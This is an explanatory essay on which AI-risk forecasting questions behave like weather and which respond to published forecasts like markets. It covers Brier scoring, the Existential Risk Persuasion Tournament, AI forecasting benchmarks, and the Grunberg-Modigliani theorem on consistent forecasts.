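# Which AI risk questions can be forecast like the weather, and which respond to the forecast like markets

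## Why some forecasts change what they predict

A forecast is a statement about something that nobody yet knows, often with a probability attached. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, people may take umbrellas, but the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. A forecast about a bank can affect the outcome. If a respected forecaster announces that a certain bank will fail this month, depositors will ask for their money. A bank lends out most of what it takes in, so it can't repay everyone at once, and it may close even though it was sound before the announcement.

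People who study AI risk publish forecasts on both kinds of question. Predictions have little effect on whether an existing AI system will pass a certain exam, but a company's decision to delay a dangerous product may depend a good deal on what its managers have read about the danger.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private predictions from public ones, a distinction that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take up in *Performative Prediction* (2023). A private forecast is known only to its maker, so it cannot change the outcome, while a public forecast has reached people who could act on it. A question is reflexive when its outcome depends in part on forecasts about it, as the bank's fate does. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that prominently displays a video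 it expects a visitor to like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. In their example, a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. The effect can also be partial. For example, publishing a 60% chance of a strike might raise the true chance from 30% to 35%.

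### How far ahead weather forecasts reach

Weather forecasting works because meteorologists know the physics of moving air and heat, and because satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the atmosphere around the clock. Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes its accuracy scores, and in 2025 it began issuing operational forecasts from a machine-learning system. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, that system's errors are 5 to 15% smaller than those of the centre's physics-based model for most variables, out to 15 days. Such models learn from about forty years of reconstructed past weather, so a long, detailed record can substitute for much of the physics. ECMWF still finds it very hard to forecast three to four weeks ahead.

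No measurement of the atmosphere is perfect, and small errors grow. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, so an error would be eight times as large after fifteen. If all errors grew at that rate, each halving of the starting error would add five days to the forecast, and better instruments could push the limit back indefinitely. But errors in the smallest atmospheric motions grow fastest and then spread to the larger ones. Because of this "butterfly effect", described by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, each improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before.

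How far ahead weather can be forecast today depends on what one counts. A forecast usually passes if its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed ones. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that single forecasts from good AI models meet this standard for about nine days. Averaging many runs with slightly different starting conditions extends the range, and Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate of about 23 days for such ensembles. They also cite a study in which forecasts for the middle latitudes would beat a simple baseline for only about 15 days, even if errors in the starting conditions were cut to a tenth of today's.

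Their own experiment suggests that the limit is further away. For 732 starting times in 2020, they searched for the initial conditions from which Google DeepMind's model GraphCast would have made the best forecast. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a subset that they computed at higher precision, the forecasts passed the 0.6 test for 27.5 days. But the search requires data on the weather that followed, so nobody can yet use it for a real forecast. When they fed the same initial conditions to a different model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, so part of the original gain must have come from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

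AI weather models don't show the butterfly effect, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute to training data that leave out small, fast motions. When they ran a version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time instead of 24, errors grew rapidly, much as in the butterfly effect, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The models seem to forecast well partly because they leave out the motions through which errors spread, so we can't infer the atmosphere's own limit from their success.

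Nothing in this dispute turns on who reads the forecast. More knowledge would extend a weather forecast, and keeping it secret would not.

### Morgenstern, Merton and Popper

In the 1920s, many economists hoped to predict business conditions with new statistical methods. The Harvard Economic Service, for example, sold forecasts based on regular patterns in a set of "ABC curves". Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later co-founded game theory, criticized these efforts in a 1928 book. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (as translated in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014).

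Morgenstern illustrated this problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Each man's best move depends on predicting the other's, but every prediction gives the other man a reason to act differently. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in an economy, where far more than two people are trying to predict one another.

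*It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020) summarises Morgenstern's other objections: economic data come in small samples, and the cases differ too much from one another to support statistical conclusions. These are good reasons to expect poor forecasts, but they would apply even if nobody saw the forecast and reacted to it. Morgenstern argued that forecasting was impossible without separating these data problems from the problem of people's reactions, and people still conflate the two.

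The objection that people react to forecasts also proves less than he wanted. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately the economist Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster who allows for the reaction can in principle publish a figure that still comes true, as long as small changes in the forecast don't make the outcome jump. Some reactions also help a forecast come true, and the sociologist Robert Merton studied these.

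In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) told a parable about the Last National Bank, which was flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings, the queues alarmed more depositors, and the bank failed. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for a belief that is false at first and becomes true because people act on it. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but did not discuss it further.

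Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points out that each depositor in the parable acts sensibly in running on a mere rumour, because withdrawing savings from a sound bank costs little, while leaving them in a failing one may cost everything. Biggs also loosens Merton's definition, which requires the belief to be false at the outset. Because that is often hard to establish, he asks instead whether the outcome would have been different had people believed something else.

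Runs made sound banks fail less often than Merton's parable suggests. Biggs reviewed research on American banks before federal deposit insurance. Researchers could not distinguish banks that suspended withdrawals in the panic of 1893 and later reopened from banks that came through unscathed, which suggests that runs did hit sound banks. But Biggs found little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. In the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set his story, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. Sound banks could survive because large depositors, who knew more about their finances, continued to trust them.

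An experiment that Biggs describes shows the same mixture of belief and underlying fact. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts let people download songs from a website that displayed how popular each song was, then secretly reversed the ranking. The least popular songs gained listeners and the most popular lost them. The false ranking had a large effect, but over time the very best songs climbed back up.

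Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, used the term "Oedipus effect" for a prediction's influence on the event it predicts. In the Greek legend, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. His parents abandon him to prevent it, so he later meets his father as a stranger and kills him. Popper recalls in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that he once thought this effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences. Merton also called it "peculiar to human affairs" and observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that people's expectations do not change what happens in nature.

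Popper changed his mind because in biology too, even in molecular biology, expectations often help to bring about what is expected. This is a rather weak objection to Merton, since an expectation inside an organism is not an announcement that someone can read and act on. But there are plainer reasons to doubt that this effect separates the social sciences from the natural sciences. If hydrologists forecast a flood and engineers upstream hold back water in a reservoir, the river may stay within its banks. The number of seventy-year-olds in France ten years from now is a social fact, and no forecast will change it much. The wording of the question matters too. Forecasts don't change a hurricane's path, but the number of people it kills depends on who left town after hearing one. Whether a forecast can change an outcome depends on whether somebody who hears it can affect that outcome and has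 a reason to.

### Two separate axes

Whether a question responds to forecasts is separate from whether anyone can predict it, and all four combinations occur. The examples below are placed by judgement, and the boundaries between the cells are not sharp.

| | Predictable | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome hardly responds to forecasts** | Whether it will rain tomorrow | The date of an earthquake |
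| **Outcome responds to forecasts** | Inflation under a trusted central bank target | A share price |

Both questions in the top row are weather-like, because only knowledge limits how well they can be forecast. Forecasters know enough to predict tomorrow's rain but not earthquakes. Seismologists can say which faults are dangerous and give rough odds over decades, but they have no method for predicting the day. Even if announcing a date emptied a city, it would not change when the fault slips.

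Inflation depends heavily on what people predict it will be. Suppose a central bank promises to keep inflation at 2%, and the public believes it. Firms and unions then set prices and wages with 2% in mind, which pushes inflation towards 2%. If a credible forecast of 5% appears, the bank raises interest rates to prevent it, which makes the forecast wrong. These responses are why a forecast near 2% is usually a good one. They have limits, as the jump in prices in 2021 and 2022 showed, and they keep inflation near 2% only while the public trusts the bank.

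With a share price, the reaction works against the forecaster. Suppose an analyst whom everybody trusts announces that a share now at $100 will reach $120 next month. Traders buy immediately, and the price rises to somewhere near $120. This removes the profit from knowing the forecast, so next month's price movements will mostly depend on news that nobody has heard yet. Meanwhile, rival methods of picking shares coexist. Fundamental analysts, for instance, hold that every share has an intrinsic value to which its price eventually returns. *Stock Market Prediction* treats the conflict between such methods as legitimate and as one that will last until one method gathers much stronger evidence. A question is market-like if people acting on forecasts changes its outcome or the chance of beating other forecasters on it. Inflation and share prices both qualify, though inflation is far easier to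 predict.

A track record therefore cannot show which row a question belongs in. A forecaster who correctly calls ten bank failures may know a great deal about banks, or may have an audience big enough to start a run. Merton saw that a prophet whose prediction causes the event would cite the event as proof of having been right all along, and he called the result a "reign of error". Failed forecasts are just as ambiguous. Before the year 2000, engineers warned that computers would break down when the date rolled over, and companies and governments spent heavily on repairs. Little broke, but nobody can tell from that outcome alone whether the warning was mistaken or led to repairs that prevented the breakdowns.

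### AI forecasts and their readers

Forecasts about AI risk mostly concern a few kinds of outcome. Some are about technical progress, such as when a model will reach a given test score or how much computing power developers will use to train the next one. Others are about decisions, such as whether a company will postpone a release or a legislature will pass a safety law. The questions that draw people to the subject are how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by some date and whether rival developers will cut corners as they race each other.

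Far fewer people read these forecasts than read weather forecasts, but they include many of the people whose choices will decide the outcome: executives and researchers at AI companies, investors, journalists, officials who draft rules, and safety researchers choosing what to work on. A farmer who reads that rain is coming can't stop it, but a chief executive who reads that a competitor will probably have a stronger model by spring can order the company's engineers to work faster. Readers who can act on a forecast won't necessarily do so, and on some questions even they can do very little.

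## Measuring whether forecasters beat a simple baseline

Someone who predicts a dry day in Cairo every day of the year will nearly always be right without knowing any meteorology. A high rate of correct forecasts therefore doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything. To test for that, we have to score the forecasts and compare their score with that of a simple rule on the same questions. Like any track record, this comparison doesn't show whether the forecasts affect the outcomes.

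### Scores and skill

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, proposed in 1950 by Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average squared difference between that number and the stated probability, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

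Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives a forecaster the best expected score when she reports what she believes. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more decisive, it rises to 0.25, which is worse. Without the squaring, she would do best by saying 100%. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest forecasts a proper scoring rule, but it is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome.

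A Brier score means little by itself, because some questions are much easier than others. The skill score allows for this by bringing in a reference forecast, which is a simple rule applied to the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, or 100%. One who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has negative skill.

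### Why good calibration is not enough

Suppose Anna forecasts 100 events. She gives 50 of them a 10% chance and the other 50 a 30% chance, and 20 of the 100 happen.

| Anna's forecast | Events forecast | Events that happened | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 5 × 0.81 + 45 × 0.01 = 4.5 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 10.5 |

The squared gaps add up to 15, so her Brier score is 0.15. Her calibration is perfect, since exactly 10% of the events in one group happened and 30% in the other.

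In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the events. It equals the share that happened times the share that didn't, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and it is largest when half of them happen. Reliability measures errors of calibration. It is the average, over all the events, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed rate among events given that probability. Despite the name, a low number is good, and Anna's is 0. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's observed rate and the overall rate. Anna's groups came out at 10% and 30%, each 10 points away from 20%, so her resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives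 0 − 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.15, as before.

Now suppose that Ben gives each of the 100 events a 20% chance. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones, and his Brier score is 0.16. With Ben as the reference, Anna's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.16, or about 6%, so her forecasts are only slightly better than his.

Clara is the best forecaster of the three, even though her calibration is the worst. She also gives 50 events a 10% chance and 50 a 30% chance, but she sorts them better. Only 1 event in her lower group happens, compared with 19 in her upper group. Her reliability is 0.0064, her resolution is 0.0324 and her Brier score is 0.134, which makes her skill 16%. If somebody noticed the pattern and restated her forecasts as 2% and 38%, her skill would rise to 20%. Restating Anna's forecasts wouldn't help, because they already reflect all the sorting she has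 done.

According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Good calibration is useful because readers can take a stated 30% at face value. But a forecaster who always gives the base rate can also be well calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't show that forecasters beat a simple baseline.

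### Choosing the reference forecast

Anna's skill depends heavily on the reference. On the same forecasts, she has a skill of 6% compared with Ben and 40% compared with somebody who answers 50% to everything. A sensible reference is the best simple rule that somebody could have used at the time. Ben's 20% doesn't strictly qualify, since nobody knew beforehand that 20 of the events would happen. In practice, the base rate has to come from earlier cases, such as the share of similar bills that became law in past sessions.

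The natural baseline is no change for a quantity that moves slowly and a continued trend for one that has been growing steadily. Scores on AI tests usually rise, so a forecaster who beats "no change" on them has shown very little, and a trend is a fairer baseline. Where people bet on a question, the market price is usually even harder to beat, because traders have already acted on what they know. Scorers should choose the baseline before seeing the results, because it is very tempting afterwards to pick one that makes the forecasters look good.

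Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) tested forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected from several teams during the first two waves. One week ahead, no team did better than a simple statistical rule based on past deaths. Three and four weeks ahead, some teams did, mostly in the first wave. A plain average of all the teams' forecasts was among the best performers. The teams may have done better at longer ranges because next week's deaths depend mostly on past infections, which the recent death count already reflects, so knowledge of epidemics has more to add further out. A forecaster can therefore have skill at one range and none at another, and a single score for all ranges would hide that difference.

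### Why AI questions give so little evidence

Even a skilled forecaster needs many questions to prove her skill. If Anna's probabilities are exactly right, her lead over Ben averages 0.01 per question, but on single questions it ranges from −0.17 to +0.15. Over 100 independent questions, the standard error of her average lead is about 0.008, so a lead of 0.01 could easily be luck. She would need about 240 questions for a lead of that size to be two standard errors above zero, roughly the usual requirement.

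AI questions are rarely independent. Suppose a tournament asks whether any model will pass each of ten difficult exams by December. One advance in training might produce a model that passes all ten in the same week. Forecasters would then get all ten questions right or wrong depending on whether they expected that advance. If 100 questions fall into ten groups of ten, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, then by a rough statistical correction they carry about as much information as 18 independent questions. Adding questions about different things, over different years, would help more than adding exams, which would barely help.

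Forecasters of rare events are hard to compare because so few of the events happen. Suppose 50 unrelated accidents each have a 1% chance of occurring this year. Dan forecasts 1% for each, and Eva forecasts 0.1%. There is a 60% chance that none of the accidents occurs, and Eva would then get the better score even though Dan is right. Their scores would differ only slightly, but the tenfold difference between their forecasts could decide how much a government should spend on prevention. For a catastrophe that would end civilization, there won't even be a useful list of past cases.

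### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to score forecasters on AI and other global risks grew out of work on ordinary political questions. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a large forecasting tournament. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, the tournament showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify individuals and methods that substantially outperform baselines. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues called the most accurate participants "superforecasters", a name now also used for other forecasters with excellent records.

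Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions covered the next few years and others the year 2100. Participants also tried to persuade one another. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views would come to disagree less, and whether those who forecast the near future well hold particular beliefs about the distant future.

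The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. AI had progressed much faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes on four measures: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; QuALITY, a test of reading long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

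| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but not well. If we score the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the experts' 8.6% earns a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% earns 0.95. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have earned 0.25. The superforecasters' four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because language models got better at mathematics, general knowledge and reading over the same few years and for much the same reasons.

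Participants overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

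Across all 38 questions, the two kinds of forecaster were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to the 3rd percentile.

But individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for the AI tests, but it did well overall because most questions weren't like them. The result is a reason to doubt people's general ability to improve on simple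 rules, though we can't infer from it that the same rules would outperform forecasters on AI questions alone.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the medians beat "no change", and none that they beat the trend. Combining forecasts helps because people's errors partly cancel. If one person gives an event 20% and another 60%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the midpoint of 40% scores 0.16. Errors that everybody shares don't cancel, so if everyone underestimates AI, the median will too.

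The organizers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on existential risk to trust, but people who scored well on the settled questions were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as people who scored badly. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. I would not take this as strong evidence that short-run accuracy and views on existential risk are unrelated.

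Thirty-eight partly overlapping questions give only a rough measure of anyone's accuracy, which tends to make any correlation harder to detect. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

### Who forecasts best now

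All the forecasters in the tournament were people. Since then, AI systems have become about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, economics and world events. The evidence comes mainly from two ongoing competitions.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that keeps adding questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. In October 2025 superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

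By July 2026 that lead had probably disappeared, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that equally good forecasters would show a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from them, with p-values of about 0.15. These results don't prove that there is no difference, and the institute claims only that parity is likely.

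Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison are old, all dating from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with little chance to update. They normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. Good Judgment has an interest here, but the objection is fair, and the institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

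Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) took the market price as the reference forecast and used the benchmark's public data to test whether any entry beat it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better.

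Only the superforecasters and one version of Cassi's system came close. On 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a skill of 17% over the price. Dominus argues that these two results should stand without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already near the top of the same leaderboard.

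The market price also accounts for much of the ordinary models' performance. ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without the price. On its index, where answering 50% to every question earns 50 points, they score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. According to Dominus, they would have scored 70.93 by submitting the price unchanged.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, FutureEval, in which people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. The organizers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is about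 the difference between giving the right answer 50.1% and giving it 50%. The two-sided p-value was 0.935.

The high p-value and small gap imply a standard error of about three points, so the results are consistent with a true lead of roughly six points for either side. The professionals' lead still clearly shrank, from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 points by spring 2026. A 20.03-point lead is like giving the right answer a 61% probability when the bots gave it 50%.

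The best individual forecasters may still be human. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the summer, although a ranking of individuals depends more on luck than a comparison of teams does. Adding more bots to the team worsened its performance, and all 274 together scored 12.08 points below the professionals. Taking a median helps when all the forecasters are reasonably good, but many weak bots can pull the median away from the strong bots' forecasts.

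de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, offers an explanation for the bots' improvement. In half an hour, he writes, a language model can do research that would take him a week. For a question about an Ethiopian election, one system read the official results in Amharic. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with the company that built that system, had argued a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, and that judgement matters less than he had believed, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do.

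It is less clear how far this skill extends. Alexander (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*) considers AI systems equal or superior to top human forecasters on traditional questions. But he reports that in tests about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a stock market would fare if a particular party won an election. He also treats AI progress as an exception, because the best human and AI forecasters have both kept underestimating it.

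## Testing whether a forecast can change its own outcome

We can't tell from scores whether forecasts affected their outcomes, so we have to ask what the people who read a forecast would do, and whether they would have done the same without it.

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls a prediction reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the predicted event. Earlier philosophers required publication to turn a false prediction into a true one, or a true one into a false one. Kopec argues against this requirement with an imaginary election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and the last ten voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of about 0.1%. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had planned to stay at home come out to vote for him.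 Smith now needs all ten coins, so Jones's chance has risen to about 99.9%. The older definition excludes this case because the announcement didn't make Jones's victory certain. Kopec's definition includes it, along with much weaker effects.

### Five checks

*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses the conditions for a reflexive prediction that the philosopher Roger Buck listed in 1963. Publication must give people a belief they would otherwise lack, they must act on that belief, and their actions must change whether the prediction comes true. The checks below adapt Buck's conditions to published probabilities. They are a rule of thumb and take judgement to apply.

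1. Who will read the forecast?
2. Can any of those readers change the outcome?
3. Would this particular number make them act differently?
4. Do they have time to act?
5. Would they be reacting to the forecast, or to the evidence beneath it?

If nobody relevant reads the forecast, or the readers can't or won't act on it in time, the question is weather-like for that forecaster.

A forecast often reaches more people than the forecaster intends. A website may average her number with a hundred others, and a newspaper may print the average, so it makes sense to ask who will see the average too. Harel mentions an odd exception in which publication affects the outcome although no reader reacts. A scholar who predicts how many articles certain journals will publish this year may be right only because one of those journals published the prediction as an article. Harel doesn't count this as a real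 case, since nobody acted on a belief, and a forecaster can easily allow for it by adding one to the predicted count.

Readers of a forecast who can affect the outcome may make it more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of forecast that hospitals use. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital tends to defeat itself, because doctors can arrange extra care after discharge and prevent the return. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient then dies, so this kind of forecast tends to fulfil itself.

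Whether a forecast makes people act depends on what they already believed and how high a probability they need before acting. A regulator who already puts a risk at 4% learns nothing from a forecast of 4%. A regulator who steps in above 2% may ignore a change from 3% to 4% but respond strongly to a change from 1.9% to 2.1%. The same question can therefore be reflexive over one range of forecasts and weather-like over another.

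A short deadline rules out many of the ways people could react to a forecast. A forecast on Friday may sway a few votes in a legislature on Monday, but it can't get a data centre built by Christmas. Readers have decades to respond to a forecast about 2100, but it will have little effect if people forget it before then.

### Reactions that would come anyway

The last check is easy to get wrong because people can react to a danger without reacting to the forecast about it. Suppose a company's engineers find that its new model can help amateurs break into power stations, and the managers read the test results and start to discuss a delay. A forecaster outside the company has read the same results, expects the managers to be worried, and publishes a 30% chance that the model will be released by June. The managers' reaction to the danger will affect the release date. But if they would make the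 same decision without seeing her forecast, her 30% already accounts for their reaction, and the question is weather-like for her.

Now suppose the managers had dismissed the test results, and her forecast leads investors to call them and ask what is wrong. The delay that follows wouldn't have happened without the forecast, so its likelihood depends on the number she publishes. If she had published 90%, the investors might not have called.

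We can separate the two cases by imagining that the evidence stays public but nobody publishes the forecast. Anything people would still do is an ordinary cause that the forecast should include, like the wind in a weather model. Only the changes caused by publishing the forecast are reflexive. Often both are present, because a forecast can draw attention to public evidence that busy people hadn't read.

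It is difficult to separate a forecast's effect on an outcome from the outcome's other causes afterwards. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied this problem for models that make predictions about individuals, such as whether a borrower will default. A lender charges higher interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. But the model computes its prediction from the borrower's records, so borrowers with the same records always get the same prediction. If borrowers with bad records often default, researchers can't tell from the data how much of this is due to the borrowers' circumstances and how much is due to the higher interest they were charged because of the prediction.

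Mendler-Dünner and her colleagues found three situations in which the effects can be separated. If the predictions include some randomness, a researcher can compare similar borrowers who received different predictions. If the model sorts people into a few grades, borrowers just above and just below a cut-off have almost the same records but different predictions. If the model is much more complicated than the real link between records and defaults, its irregularities produce patterns in defaults that the records alone wouldn't. Researchers can use these situations only if somebody kept the predictions.

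A forecasting site could do something similar by withholding a random half of its forecasts, or by rounding them to the nearest 10%, so that 44% appears as 40% and 46% appears as 50%. Comparing the outcomes would show the effect of publication, but only over a great many similar questions. Most decisions by AI companies and governments are one-offs, so for them we usually have to rely on judgement.

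### One question, two forecasters

Harel argues that a prediction can be reflexive only in relation to the people who would react to it. The five checks can therefore give different results for two people forecasting the same event.

Whether a country will restrict exports of advanced computer chips by December can be a weather-like question for one forecaster but not for another. If a hobbyist posts 70% on a forecasting site under a pseudonym, a few dozen people with no say over trade policy see it, and the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If the prime minister tells reporters that the chance is 70%, foreign buyers will rush to stock up, chipmakers will lobby against the plan, and officials will start drafting rules because they take the remark as a hint. The prime minister has to allow for these reactions to work out an accurate number.

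The hobbyist still has to account for reactions to other people's forecasts. If she expects the prime minister to speak next week, she can include the speech's likely effect in her 70%, just as she would include an election or a war. The question may still be hard for her, but because she is obscure, her own forecast doesn't change the outcome.

### The response function and the 1954 theorem

We can describe how a forecast affects its own outcome with a response function q(p), which gives the true probability of the event when a forecaster publishes the probability p. For a weather-like question, q(p) is the same for every p. If q(p) rises with p, forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling, and if it falls, they tend to be self-defeating. A forecast is consistent if q(p) = p, meaning that the published probability is still correct after people have reacted to it.

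Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper the same year, proved that at least one consistent forecast exists whenever the response function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. For a single probability, the proof uses the gap between the true probability and the published one, q(p) − p. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't be negative when the forecaster publishes 0 or positive when she publishes 1. The gap also changes without jumps as p moves from 0 to 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal zero for at least one p, and that p is a consistent forecast.

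Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show the same thing with a drawing. A square has the published probability along the bottom, the true probability up the side, and a diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. Each point where it does is a consistent forecast, because the published and true probabilities are equal there.

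The theorem doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know the response function. Grunberg and Modigliani imagined a forecast of the price of a good whose suppliers plan production around the price they expect. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that to find the consistent price, the forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far the suppliers will believe the forecast. If they only half believe it, the consistent price is different.

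The theorem's conditions fail in some settings. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction sometimes didn't exist unless the forecaster drew on a very narrow class of data, even though the economy was otherwise well behaved.

### A forecast that defeats itself

Buck's standard example is an economist who predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut doesn't happen, and the price may rise slightly.

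For an example with numbers, suppose that a security firm publishes the probability that hackers will steal a certain company's newest AI model this year. If nobody raises the alarm, the chance is 60%. The more alarming the forecast, the more the company spends on protection, and every 10 points in the forecast cut the true chance by 5 points:

q(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

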